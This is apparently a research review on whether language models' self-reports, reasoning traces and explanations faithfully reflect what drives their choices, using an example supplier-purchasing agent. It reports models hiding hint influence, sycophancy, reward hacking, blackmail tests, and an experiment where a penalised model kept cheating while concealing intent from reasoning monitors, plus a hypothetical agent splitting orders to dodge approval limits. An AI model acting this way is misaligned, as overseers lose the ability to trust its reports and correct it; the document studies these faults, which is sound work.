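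To reduce the bypass, they also overwrote the number during training and trained the model to report the new value. This removed most of the bypass and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. Random weights protect Plunkett and colleagues' held-out characters from the simplest form of bypass, because the wording of a question about Macbeth's condo gives no clue to his tastes, but the reports about Valjean's cereal lack this protection.

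*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different skill, predicting how one's own answer would change if the question changed. Researchers trained two models on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Both kinds of training helped a lot, but a model trained on the other's record predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. According to Blandfort and Pawar, training a model on its own record also has narrow benefits and changes the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict.

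### Choices that nobody instilled

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested models on their own priorities. The study used four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models saw pairs of drugs, policies or pieces of software, with each option described by four features, each at one of three levels. For each pair, the model had to choose an option and name the feature that mattered most. The researchers removed any pair in which one option was at least as good as the other on every feature.

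For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted feature weights to the model's choices on 400 problems, then used those weights to predict its choices on 100 others. The predictions were correct 80.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all features equally, so the choices followed fairly stable priorities. However, the feature a model named matched the one that pushed hardest towards the predicted option under the fitted weights only 61.0% of the time.

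The gap between those two figures overstates how bad the reports are. The fitted weights predict the wrong option about 20% of the time, and the fitted driver is then a feature that favours the option the model turned down. A model that names a feature favouring its actual choice can't match that driver, so even a perfect reporter would score only about 80%. Close calls explain more of the disagreement. When Freedman and Toni calculated the driver from the option the model actually chose, models named a different feature in 42.0% of the cases where the top two features were closest, but in only 11.0% of those where the top feature led by the most.

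However, some of the reports were wrong about which feature had more influence. In 314 cases where the feature the model named differed from the driver fitted by regression, the researchers deleted one or the other from the description. Deleting the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the named feature changed it in 36.0%. The named feature usually had some influence, but the regression was better than the model at identifying the more influential one.

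Extended reasoning raised the match on every topic for three of the four model families. It lowered the match for the fourth, Ministral, whose reasoning version was a separately trained model. Asking in a more structured way did not help overall. When a fresh copy of the model scored how decisive each feature was, its answers were more consistent across versions of a problem but no closer to the fitted driver. A manager who gets the same answer from an agent five times therefore can't conclude that the answer is accurate.

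The influences in those experiments were all respectable reasons for a choice. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) describes an audit that also measured one few people would accept as a reason, a hotel's position in the list. The reasons models gave broadly matched the features that influenced their choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But position accounted for 4.1% of the measured importance and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% and was rarely mentioned. Brand accounted for only 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons. This is close to the pattern Nisbett and Wilson found in people, who over-reported plausible reasons and left out an implausible one.

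*Worth the Weight* compares models with 436 people choosing homes, using the method of Cash and Oppenheimer. ChatGPT-4o's stated weights matched its choices less closely than people's stated weights matched theirs. Three more advanced models, ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did as well as people or better. However, these preferences were the models' own, so common sense could have produced both the choices and the accurate reports. If a model's earlier choices are still in its context when it reports, it can also work out its weights from them.

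### What changes inside a model when its reports become accurate

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a physical difference between models that report accurately and models that don't. They repeated Plunkett and colleagues' procedure on Qwen3, a family of models whose internals anyone can inspect. They left the original models unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to each layer. Layers are the successive stages that process the input, and the largest model in the study has 64.

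The largest model learned to make choices that matched the target weights long before it learned to report the weights behind them. In an early snapshot of its training, the weights fitted to its choices correlated 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the fitted weights. In a later snapshot, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, even though the training never included any reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the new preferences. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports and choices ended up negatively correlated, which the researchers cannot fully explain.

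A developer who confirms that an agent follows its purchasing policy cannot conclude that the agent can describe that policy. The delay between accurate choices and accurate reports may be peculiar to this model and set-up. When the researchers let the largest Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports showed no early slump. In Gemma-4, Google's family of open models, accurate reports developed only in the larger of the two sizes tested, and when they did, they developed alongside accurate choices.

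The researchers then removed the adapter from successive groups of layers. The later, accurate snapshot responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one did, which suggests that information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model already has machinery for putting information into words, but that this machinery can only use information that reaches it in time. Preferences stored in late layers could still affect the model's choice but would arrive too late to be included in its report.

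A further experiment supports this idea. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences badly when it had adapters on all 40 layers, but much better when it had them on only the first 10, 15 or 20. With adapters only on later layers, the correlation between its reports and its choices was around zero or below. The researchers still don't know why training moves the information.

To test whether reports and choices share a cause, the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. The method turns the whole adapter up from zero to full strength in a few steps. At each step it calculates how the output would respond to a small change in every part, and from this it estimates all the contributions together. The network has too many parts to switch off and test one at a time.

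Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of a model contributed while it was choosing and again while it was reporting, then compared the two lists of contributions. Their measure, attribution similarity, is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. They applied it to 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character from the same data and chose well, but only one reported faithfully. The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36.

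The same pattern appears across layers. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. Because attribution scores are only estimates, the researchers tested them by activating only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task. They then measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to restore the same amount.

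This method could eventually be very useful, because it tests a report without anyone having to understand or verify what the report says. But it can't yet certify an individual agent. Scores varied widely among the faithful models and overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones, so a low score is weak evidence against a model. The design may also be confounded, because every faithful model was built on the late snapshot and every unfaithful one on the early snapshot, and the snapshots may differ in other ways. Across 100 characters within the early snapshot alone, similarity and faithfulness correlated only weakly, at about 0.2.

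### Detecting a planted state

Lindsey tested grounding more directly, by changing a model's internal state and asking about it. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capitals, then subtracted its activity on an ordinary prompt to get a pattern that represented capital letters. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In the capitals trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

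Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the injection at the best layer and strength. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and warns that models may invent the details they add about what the thought felt like.

In another experiment, closer to the question of an agent's reasons, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity from before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its answer depended partly on that earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make it claim a choice it had not made by altering that state.

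Later studies disagree about how widespread the ability is, partly because models may not show it in their answers. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model denied injections even when its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting them. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the denials in part to training that teaches models to refuse requests. When researchers disabled the refusal mechanism in Google's Gemma3-27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on a very large model from Meta.

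Researchers also disagree about what a success means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that open models can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is, and then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt's text, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models seem to detect that their state is unusual, which is simpler than detecting what has happened to it.

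Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a model at which of nine sentences someone had tampered with its internal activity. They also trained a very simple classifier to answer the same question from that activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance. By the end of that stage, the model reached 89.6%. The classifier beat chance even on a network with random, untrained parameters. The tampering evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could find it without any wider view of its own processing.

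This limitation is serious for the supplier agent. A heavy weight on price is part of how the agent normally works, so there is no reason to expect a detector of unusual states to respond to it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) is more discouraging, because it shows that a state can drive behaviour and be available to a model without appearing in the model's reports. Researchers injected a state representing pain, which changed the models' behaviour. They could still read the state at the point where the answer formed, and could train a model to name it without error. Without that training, the models did not report it more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

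### From condo choices to open-ended work

The experiments on trained-in weights differ from the case of a long-running agent's values in two important ways. The trained preferences belonged to characters the model was playing, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Training also stored those preferences in the model's parameters, whereas shifts in a long-running agent's priorities usually come from its notes. None of the experiments tested whether a model's reports stay accurate after that kind of change.

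A model may not have a single set of weights to report, either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the setting in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than one, based on paired choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. So an agent's report could be accurate for routine orders but wrong for urgent ones.

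Weights can also change when the task is more complicated than a choice between two options. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences from direct questioning with those that models showed in strategic games. Direct questioning made every model appear to care a great deal about the environment, but the games gave much lower estimates. If purchasing works the same way, test comparisons might overstate how much the supplier agent will care about labour standards when it negotiates price and deadlines at once.

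Some studies come closer to real work by giving the models' choices consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models had to perform the tasks they picked. They showed real preferences. For example, they chose the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. But all twenty had similar preferences, so a model could report its own accurately without any knowledge specific to itself. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines whether such preferences affect effort. It kept a writing task the same, changed only whether success would bring about something the model preferred or something it didn't, and had judges rate the work blind. It reports a gap between preferences and behaviour, so a preference measured in paired choices may be a poor guide to how hard an agent will work.

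Assuming that weights simply add up appears to matter little, at least in simple tasks. Freedman and Toni also tried two more flexible models of choice, including one that let every combination of features have its own effect. The share of named features that matched the fitted driver was 61.0% under the additive model and 60.9% and 60.5% under the more flexible ones.

In open-ended work, the agent also decides which options to compare. If the supplier agent rejects firms below a safety floor and then buys on price, a regression on the final comparisons would give safety a weight near zero, and the agent's claim to put safety first would look false even if safety had ruled out half the firms. To detect the floor, the manager would have to include the rejected firms in the data, or test the agent with made-up bids from firms below the floor and see whether a low enough price ever wins.

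## How faithful a model's explanation of a single answer is

Fitted weights describe how an agent tends to choose across many decisions, but a manager often wants to know why it made a particular one, such as buying from a certain firm in March. The reason might be found in the agent's reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the working text that many models write before they answer. It might also be found in the explanation the agent gives its reader, either in the answer itself or when someone asks later. Researchers test both kinds of text by checking whether the text mentions something known to have changed the answer, or whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do next.

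### Adding a hint

The hint test adapts Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment for models. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again in a fresh session with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The researcher discards cases where the answer stays the same, because the hint may not have influenced those answers.

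In 2023 Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of planting hints in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed hints their reasoning never mentioned. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied this approach to models trained to reason at length. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

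In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger version on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The first hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and the second that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation. The third placed the option in an answer key in the question's metadata, the fourth described it as what the automatic grader expected, and the fifth presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth had no text and only moved the option to the top of the list.

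The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each reasoning trace depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

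How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. The last figure is the most worrying for a long-running agent, which constantly reads notes on its own past decisions. If the supplier agent picks a firm mainly because its notes show it picked the same firm last month, it may well cite the merits of the bid in its explanation instead.

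All these rates depend on the classifier, the method for deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young also tried a classifier that first searched for certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and passed only the traces without them to a panel of three models. With this classifier, the overall rate was 82.6%. The rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, presumably because nearly every trace mentioned the professor but far fewer made clear that the professor's opinion had determined the answer.

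Some models rank very differently under the two classifiers, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the stricter judge, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A company using these scores to choose between two models should therefore be wary of small differences and should not compare scores from different studies.

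### What reaches the final answer

The text in an identity file resembles a final answer more than a reasoning trace, because the agent writes it for a reader after the work is done. Young searched reasoning traces and final answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers. The gap appeared in all 12 models, though its size varied. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. For Qwen3.5-27B the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%, so a model can pass most of this information on to its reader.

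In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Both trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

An overseer who read only the answers would have missed about two-thirds of these influences. An overseer who also read the traces would still have found no sign of the hint in about one in eight cases.

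The true gap may be smaller than measured, because word searches are crude. The list for the earlier-answer hint includes "consistent", which a trace might easily use about the evidence, and a long trace has more chances than a short answer to contain any given word. The prompt also asked the models to select an option, not to say what had influenced them, so an answer that leaves out the professor is an omission, which is less serious than a denial.

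Young attributes the gap to training. If rewards depend only on the final answer, a model may learn to leave out anything that would look suspicious there, while keeping it in the trace, where it helps with the work. The study didn't test this explanation, but its findings give a manager who wants to know about the March order a good reason to look for that day's trace before relying on what the agent wrote for its readers.

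### Predicting the next answer

Another weakness of hint tests is that they only work on models that fall for hints. Models do this less often as they improve, which leaves fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. If the explanation describes how the model really decides, the reader's predictions should improve.

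In one study's task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then predicts what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It makes one prediction after seeing only the original question and answer, and another after also seeing the explanation. The similar patients come from the same medical data set, so their features form plausible combinations.

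The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor guesses the supplier agent's choices correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. Accuracy rises by 9 points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30, which means the explanations eliminated 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 90% to 99% would also be 9 points, but the gain would be 0.90 because only a tenth of the original errors would remain. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

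Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Averaged over five predictors, the gains from the models' explanations ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% was impossible because a model sometimes answers the same question differently on another try. For two models, the researchers estimated the highest possible gain. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma-3-27B scored 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%, so this variation accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

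The researchers tested whether the explanations contained self-knowledge by using a version of the comparison with outside observers. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write a reasoning trace, so access to that trace can't fully explain it.

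Models' own explanations have a real but small advantage over outsiders' explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the outsiders'. In every family, the outsiders' explanations achieved at least 88% of the gain from the models' own. Most of what a reader learns from a model's explanation could therefore have come from another capable model arguing for the same answer. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's reports on their own choices had a larger advantage over observers, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

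About 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, with the highest rates in the smallest models. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a vehicle should do when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved and killed the men.

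The principle the model gave in its explanation would have kept the vehicle on course both times. Only the sex of the pedestrians had changed, so that is the obvious candidate for what changed the decision, but the explanation did not mention it. The model answered each version only once, so the reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

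Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn an agent's values from its explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce a misleading explanation than changes in race or sex. The models apparently had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task, and hiding bias doesn't seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations.

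All the questions had two possible answers, and nothing gave the models a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues do not know whether faithfulness in this harmless setting carries over to one where a model might try to hide its reasoning. Their measure is also an average, so the supplier agent's manager could not tell from a high gain whether the explanation of one order was among the misleading ones.

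### Human readers

The predictors in that study were language models, whereas a manager reading an explanation is a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. Participants made their predictions first from the original question and GPT-4's answer, and then with GPT-4's explanation as well.

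Their accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the added confidence may come from considering the same question a second time, but the explanations evidently made people feel that they understood the model much better than they did.

The participants also wrote down how they reached their guesses. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the follow-up. One explanation described programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to work out the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a vivid detail irrelevant to the next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an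 example of a persuasive explanation that can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

Explanations helped language models far more on the same task, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A human overseer may therefore gain less from the same text than Mayne and colleagues measured. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might write explanations that are more useful to people, but they might also write more persuasive ones.

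If the supplier agent says, "I chose this firm because its accident rate was below our limit," the manager has a rule to apply to the next order. An explanation like "I chose this firm because of its outstanding commitment to its workers" may leave the manager more confident but no better able to predict what the agent will do when a careless firm offers a lower price.

### Reasons that come after the choice

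The explanations discussed so far came with the answer or immediately after it. A long-running agent may have to explain a decision weeks later, when its explanation will depend on what remains of the decision in its context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a guessing game to distinguish cases where a model recovers an earlier choice from cases where it makes one up on the spot.

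An experiment gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's software wrote that reply for them, so the text up to that point was identical in every run. With fixed parameters, a model's state depends only on the text it has processed, so no run could contain a secret choice that another run of the same model lacked. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

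In another version, the instructions stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. When asked later, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, and they recovered the value listed under it in all 160 trials. In a third version, the software let the model name an option and kept that answer in the conversation, and the model stuck with it about 99% of the time. The models could therefore keep a secret choice when it was somewhere in their context.

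The model's reasons followed the same pattern. When the software prompted the model to explain a choice that had come about by chance, the model gave a reason that fitted whichever option had come up. When the instructions had supplied both a choice and a reason (option 8, because it is even-numbered), the model repeated that reason. Shkolnikov concludes that a later explanation can justify a choice without showing that the stated reason caused it.

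The recovered reason also deserves some suspicion. The experimenter assigned both the choice of option 8 and the reason for it, that 8 is even. The model reported both faithfully, so its report matched the record, even though nobody had actually chosen option 8 for that reason.

A purchase differs from this game because the agent can base its choice on the bids. Suppose the supplier agent noted in March that it had rejected the cheapest firm over its accident record. If it repeats that reason in April, the explanation is as reliable as the original note. If the log contains only the order, the agent has to infer a reason from the bids and its current habits, and it may infer correctly, as an outside analyst might. But if the two best bids were so close that the agent's chances of picking them were 55% and 45%, a random draw decided between them, and any reason the agent gives for preferring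 the winner is invented.

Explanations of mistakes can be misleading in a similar way, since the agent already knows the outcome. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then revealed the correct ages and asked the models what had led them to their guesses. One model blamed stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. When given only the texts, that model had been the least accurate of the six, no better than guessing, and the most confident. Three texts are too few to show how common this is. But anyone who learns that the youngest writer wrote the most formal answer can diagnose a stereotype, so such an admission is weak evidence that a model understands how it judges.

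### Training for better explanations

If models omit real influences from their explanations, developers might train them to mention those influences. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the prediction test into a training method. They gave a model a question with a hint and the same question without it. A second model read the reasoning trace from the version with the hint and predicted the first model's answer to the version without it. A trace counted as faithful if the prediction was correct.

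When a trace failed, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence openly, and the researchers kept the new version only if the simulator could predict correctly from it. They then trained the model towards the faithful traces and away from the unfaithful ones. The method rewards an accurate account of whether the hint mattered and does not discourage the model from following hints. A trace therefore also fails if it attributes to the hint an answer the model would have given anyway.

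The researchers scored the result with a measure that rises as a reader of the traces catches more real influences and falls with more false alarms. Training improved GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On the logical inference set, the share of real influences that the reader caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking models to be thorough or faithful worked much less well than training, although describing the test in detail helped somewhat.

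One question was about a woman who ate the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving. The user suggested that this was acceptable, and the model agreed. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its trace but justified its answer by moral standards. After training, it gave reasons in its trace why eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view. Training left the model just as sycophantic, but made the sycophancy visible in the trace.

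This success was largely limited to hints in favour of an option, for which the score rose from 34 to 72. For hints against an option, it rose only from 53 to 57. In a separate experiment, Hase and Potts trained models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions it improved because the model's answers became more predictable, rather than because its traces became more informative. Neither kind of training improved results on the other task. A developer therefore could not assume that an agent trained to admit the influence of a professor's opinion would also admit the influence of a supplier's sales language.

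A different risk is that penalising what a model writes will make its reasoning misleading. In an OpenAI experiment reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on a task. The model kept cheating but hid its intent, so anyone monitoring its reasoning might have concluded that it was behaving much better. The researchers therefore advise developers against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

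A model can avoid a penalty on text that mentions cheating either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Training strengthens whichever change lowers the penalty, so the model did not need to plan to deceive anyone to stop mentioning its cheating. Chen and colleagues found a related problem the same year, when they trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

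The same thing could happen to a self-summary. Suppose the supplier agent's developer has people rate its summaries, and they give low marks to one that includes the sentence "I sometimes split large orders to stay under the approval limit." Training on those marks would make the agent less likely to write that sentence, but it might go on splitting orders. The raters could cause this unintentionally, just by preferring reassuring summaries when they cannot see the orders.

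A safer approach would follow Hase and Potts and reward a summary for how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. The agent would then earn credit for admitting that it splits orders if it did so in a test, and lose credit for claiming to put safety first if swapping the safety records did not change its choices. The developer would have to build such tests for every tendency that matters, and would still have to penalise the behaviour itself separately, based on the orders and not on what the agent writes about them.

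## Whether a model's general account of its values describes that model

Unlike an explanation of the supplier agent's March order, a sentence such as "I value honesty" has to fit thousands of decisions, including future ones, made under different pressures and with different amounts at stake. The agent may report delivery problems frankly to its manager and still mislead a supplier about a rival's bid. To describe its own honesty accurately, it would need to know roughly how often it does each.

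As with "I put safety first", the agent may also write the sentence only because AI assistants usually do. A model may also repeat principles its developer has published, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers train models to follow these principles, so what the model repeats may well be true, but a model that repeats them would write the same sentence if the training had failed.

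### Turning a self-description into a forecast

Blandfort and Pawar tested self-descriptions by treating them as forecasts. They measured how nine models from six labs behaved on nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict its own results. Three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were tested with and without extended reasoning, so Blandfort and Pawar count twelve models in total.

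Five of the evaluations cover accuracy on exam questions, giving up a correct answer when the user objects (sycophancy), picking a wrong answer because it earns more points (reward hacking), demographic bias in decisions such as loans, and lying under pressure. The other four give the model a longer or more elaborate role. In one, it faces escalating pressure to use a forbidden tool. In two, it handles an airline customer who demands something the rules forbid, and the evaluations count how often it breaks the rules or transfers the customer to a human. In the last, it has chances to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

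Each evaluation has several conditions, and the researchers measured a rate for each one. For sycophancy, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model drops a correct answer in that subject. The model forecasts the rate for each subject as a number out of 100. The score is the correlation between forecasts and measured rates, so a model can score well even if all its forecasts are too low, as long as they are higher for the subjects where it drops correct answers more often. A model that forecasts 0% for every subject scores zero.

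| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own results on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model, shown those same results | +0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The same items, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
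| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the same items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Plain self-report had almost no predictive value. Forecasts made with the exact items were better, but they still captured less than a third of what was possible given measurement noise. The generic question did as well as the personal one, since the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within sampling error. Like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers, this result suggests that the answers came from common knowledge.

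The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own forecasts did. Some of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A further check avoided this by comparing each model's item-by-item forecasts with every model's behaviour. The forecasts correlated +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and +0.25 with the behaviour of the others. If the forecasts reflected much self-knowledge, the first correlation should have been clearly higher than the second.

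The models behaved nearly alike in exam accuracy and so had little distinctive to report, with only about 4% of the reliable variation specific to one model. They differed much more on the airline evaluations, where that share was about 97% for breaking rules and 69% for handovers. There the personal question did better than the generic one, with correlations of +0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking rules and +0.22 versus +0.02 for handovers. But each correlation rests on only seven conditions per model, and the average of other models' forecasts did about as well or better.

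After the researchers removed the part of the model's behaviour that other models' behaviour could predict, its item-by-item forecasts still had a correlation of +0.12 with what remained. The correlation might reflect self-knowledge, or only some skill at reading the questions.

### A flattering shift

Models did answer differently when asked about themselves rather than a generic agent. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, they estimated their own rates 15 points lower than a generic agent's, and the gap shrank to 9 points when they saw the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates higher, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

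A model tends to answer a "would you" question with a policy ("I would not") and a rate of exactly zero, whereas it seems to estimate a frequency when the question is about a typical assistant. In a test of different phrasings on the six smaller models, 72% of the answers to the standard personal question were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the generic version. A manager who asks the supplier agent to describe its honesty may therefore get a promise to be honest, which is little evidence of how honest it has been.

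More explicit questions produced stronger denials. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's estimates of its own rate of reward hacking averaged 75% when the question was vague, but fell to zero when the question described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, produced informative answers from one model on one evaluation, but the same wording failed on the other models the researchers tried.

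### Larger models and trained self-prediction

The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four text evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Extended reasoning improved two of the three larger models' forecasts from the exact items, but it also improved their forecasts about generic agents.

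Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach four models self-knowledge by training each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions about behaviour. The models learned to predict their own bias towards saying yes, even in categories left out of training. For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to about 0.95.

But the training also changed the bias it was teaching the models to predict, by an average of 5 percentage points for Gemma and 27 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama was therefore partly describing the model it had been before training. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but each round might shift the behaviour further. The skill also didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations. Some models improved on one or two of them, but part of the apparent gain came from training having made their behaviour more typical of models in general.

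### Limits for agents

These results are least conclusive for the kind of work a long-running agent does. In the multi-step evaluations, the model saw only the opening situation, so a poor forecast may reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction. A person who had read only the first email of a negotiation might also struggle to predict the fortieth step.

The scoring also leaves out models that behave well throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction conditions. A correlation can't be calculated without variation in behaviour, so the researchers had to drop both models from that comparison, even though a forecast of 0% would have been exactly right. The researchers could not rule out that the models had recognised the tests, in which case they might behave worse in real work.

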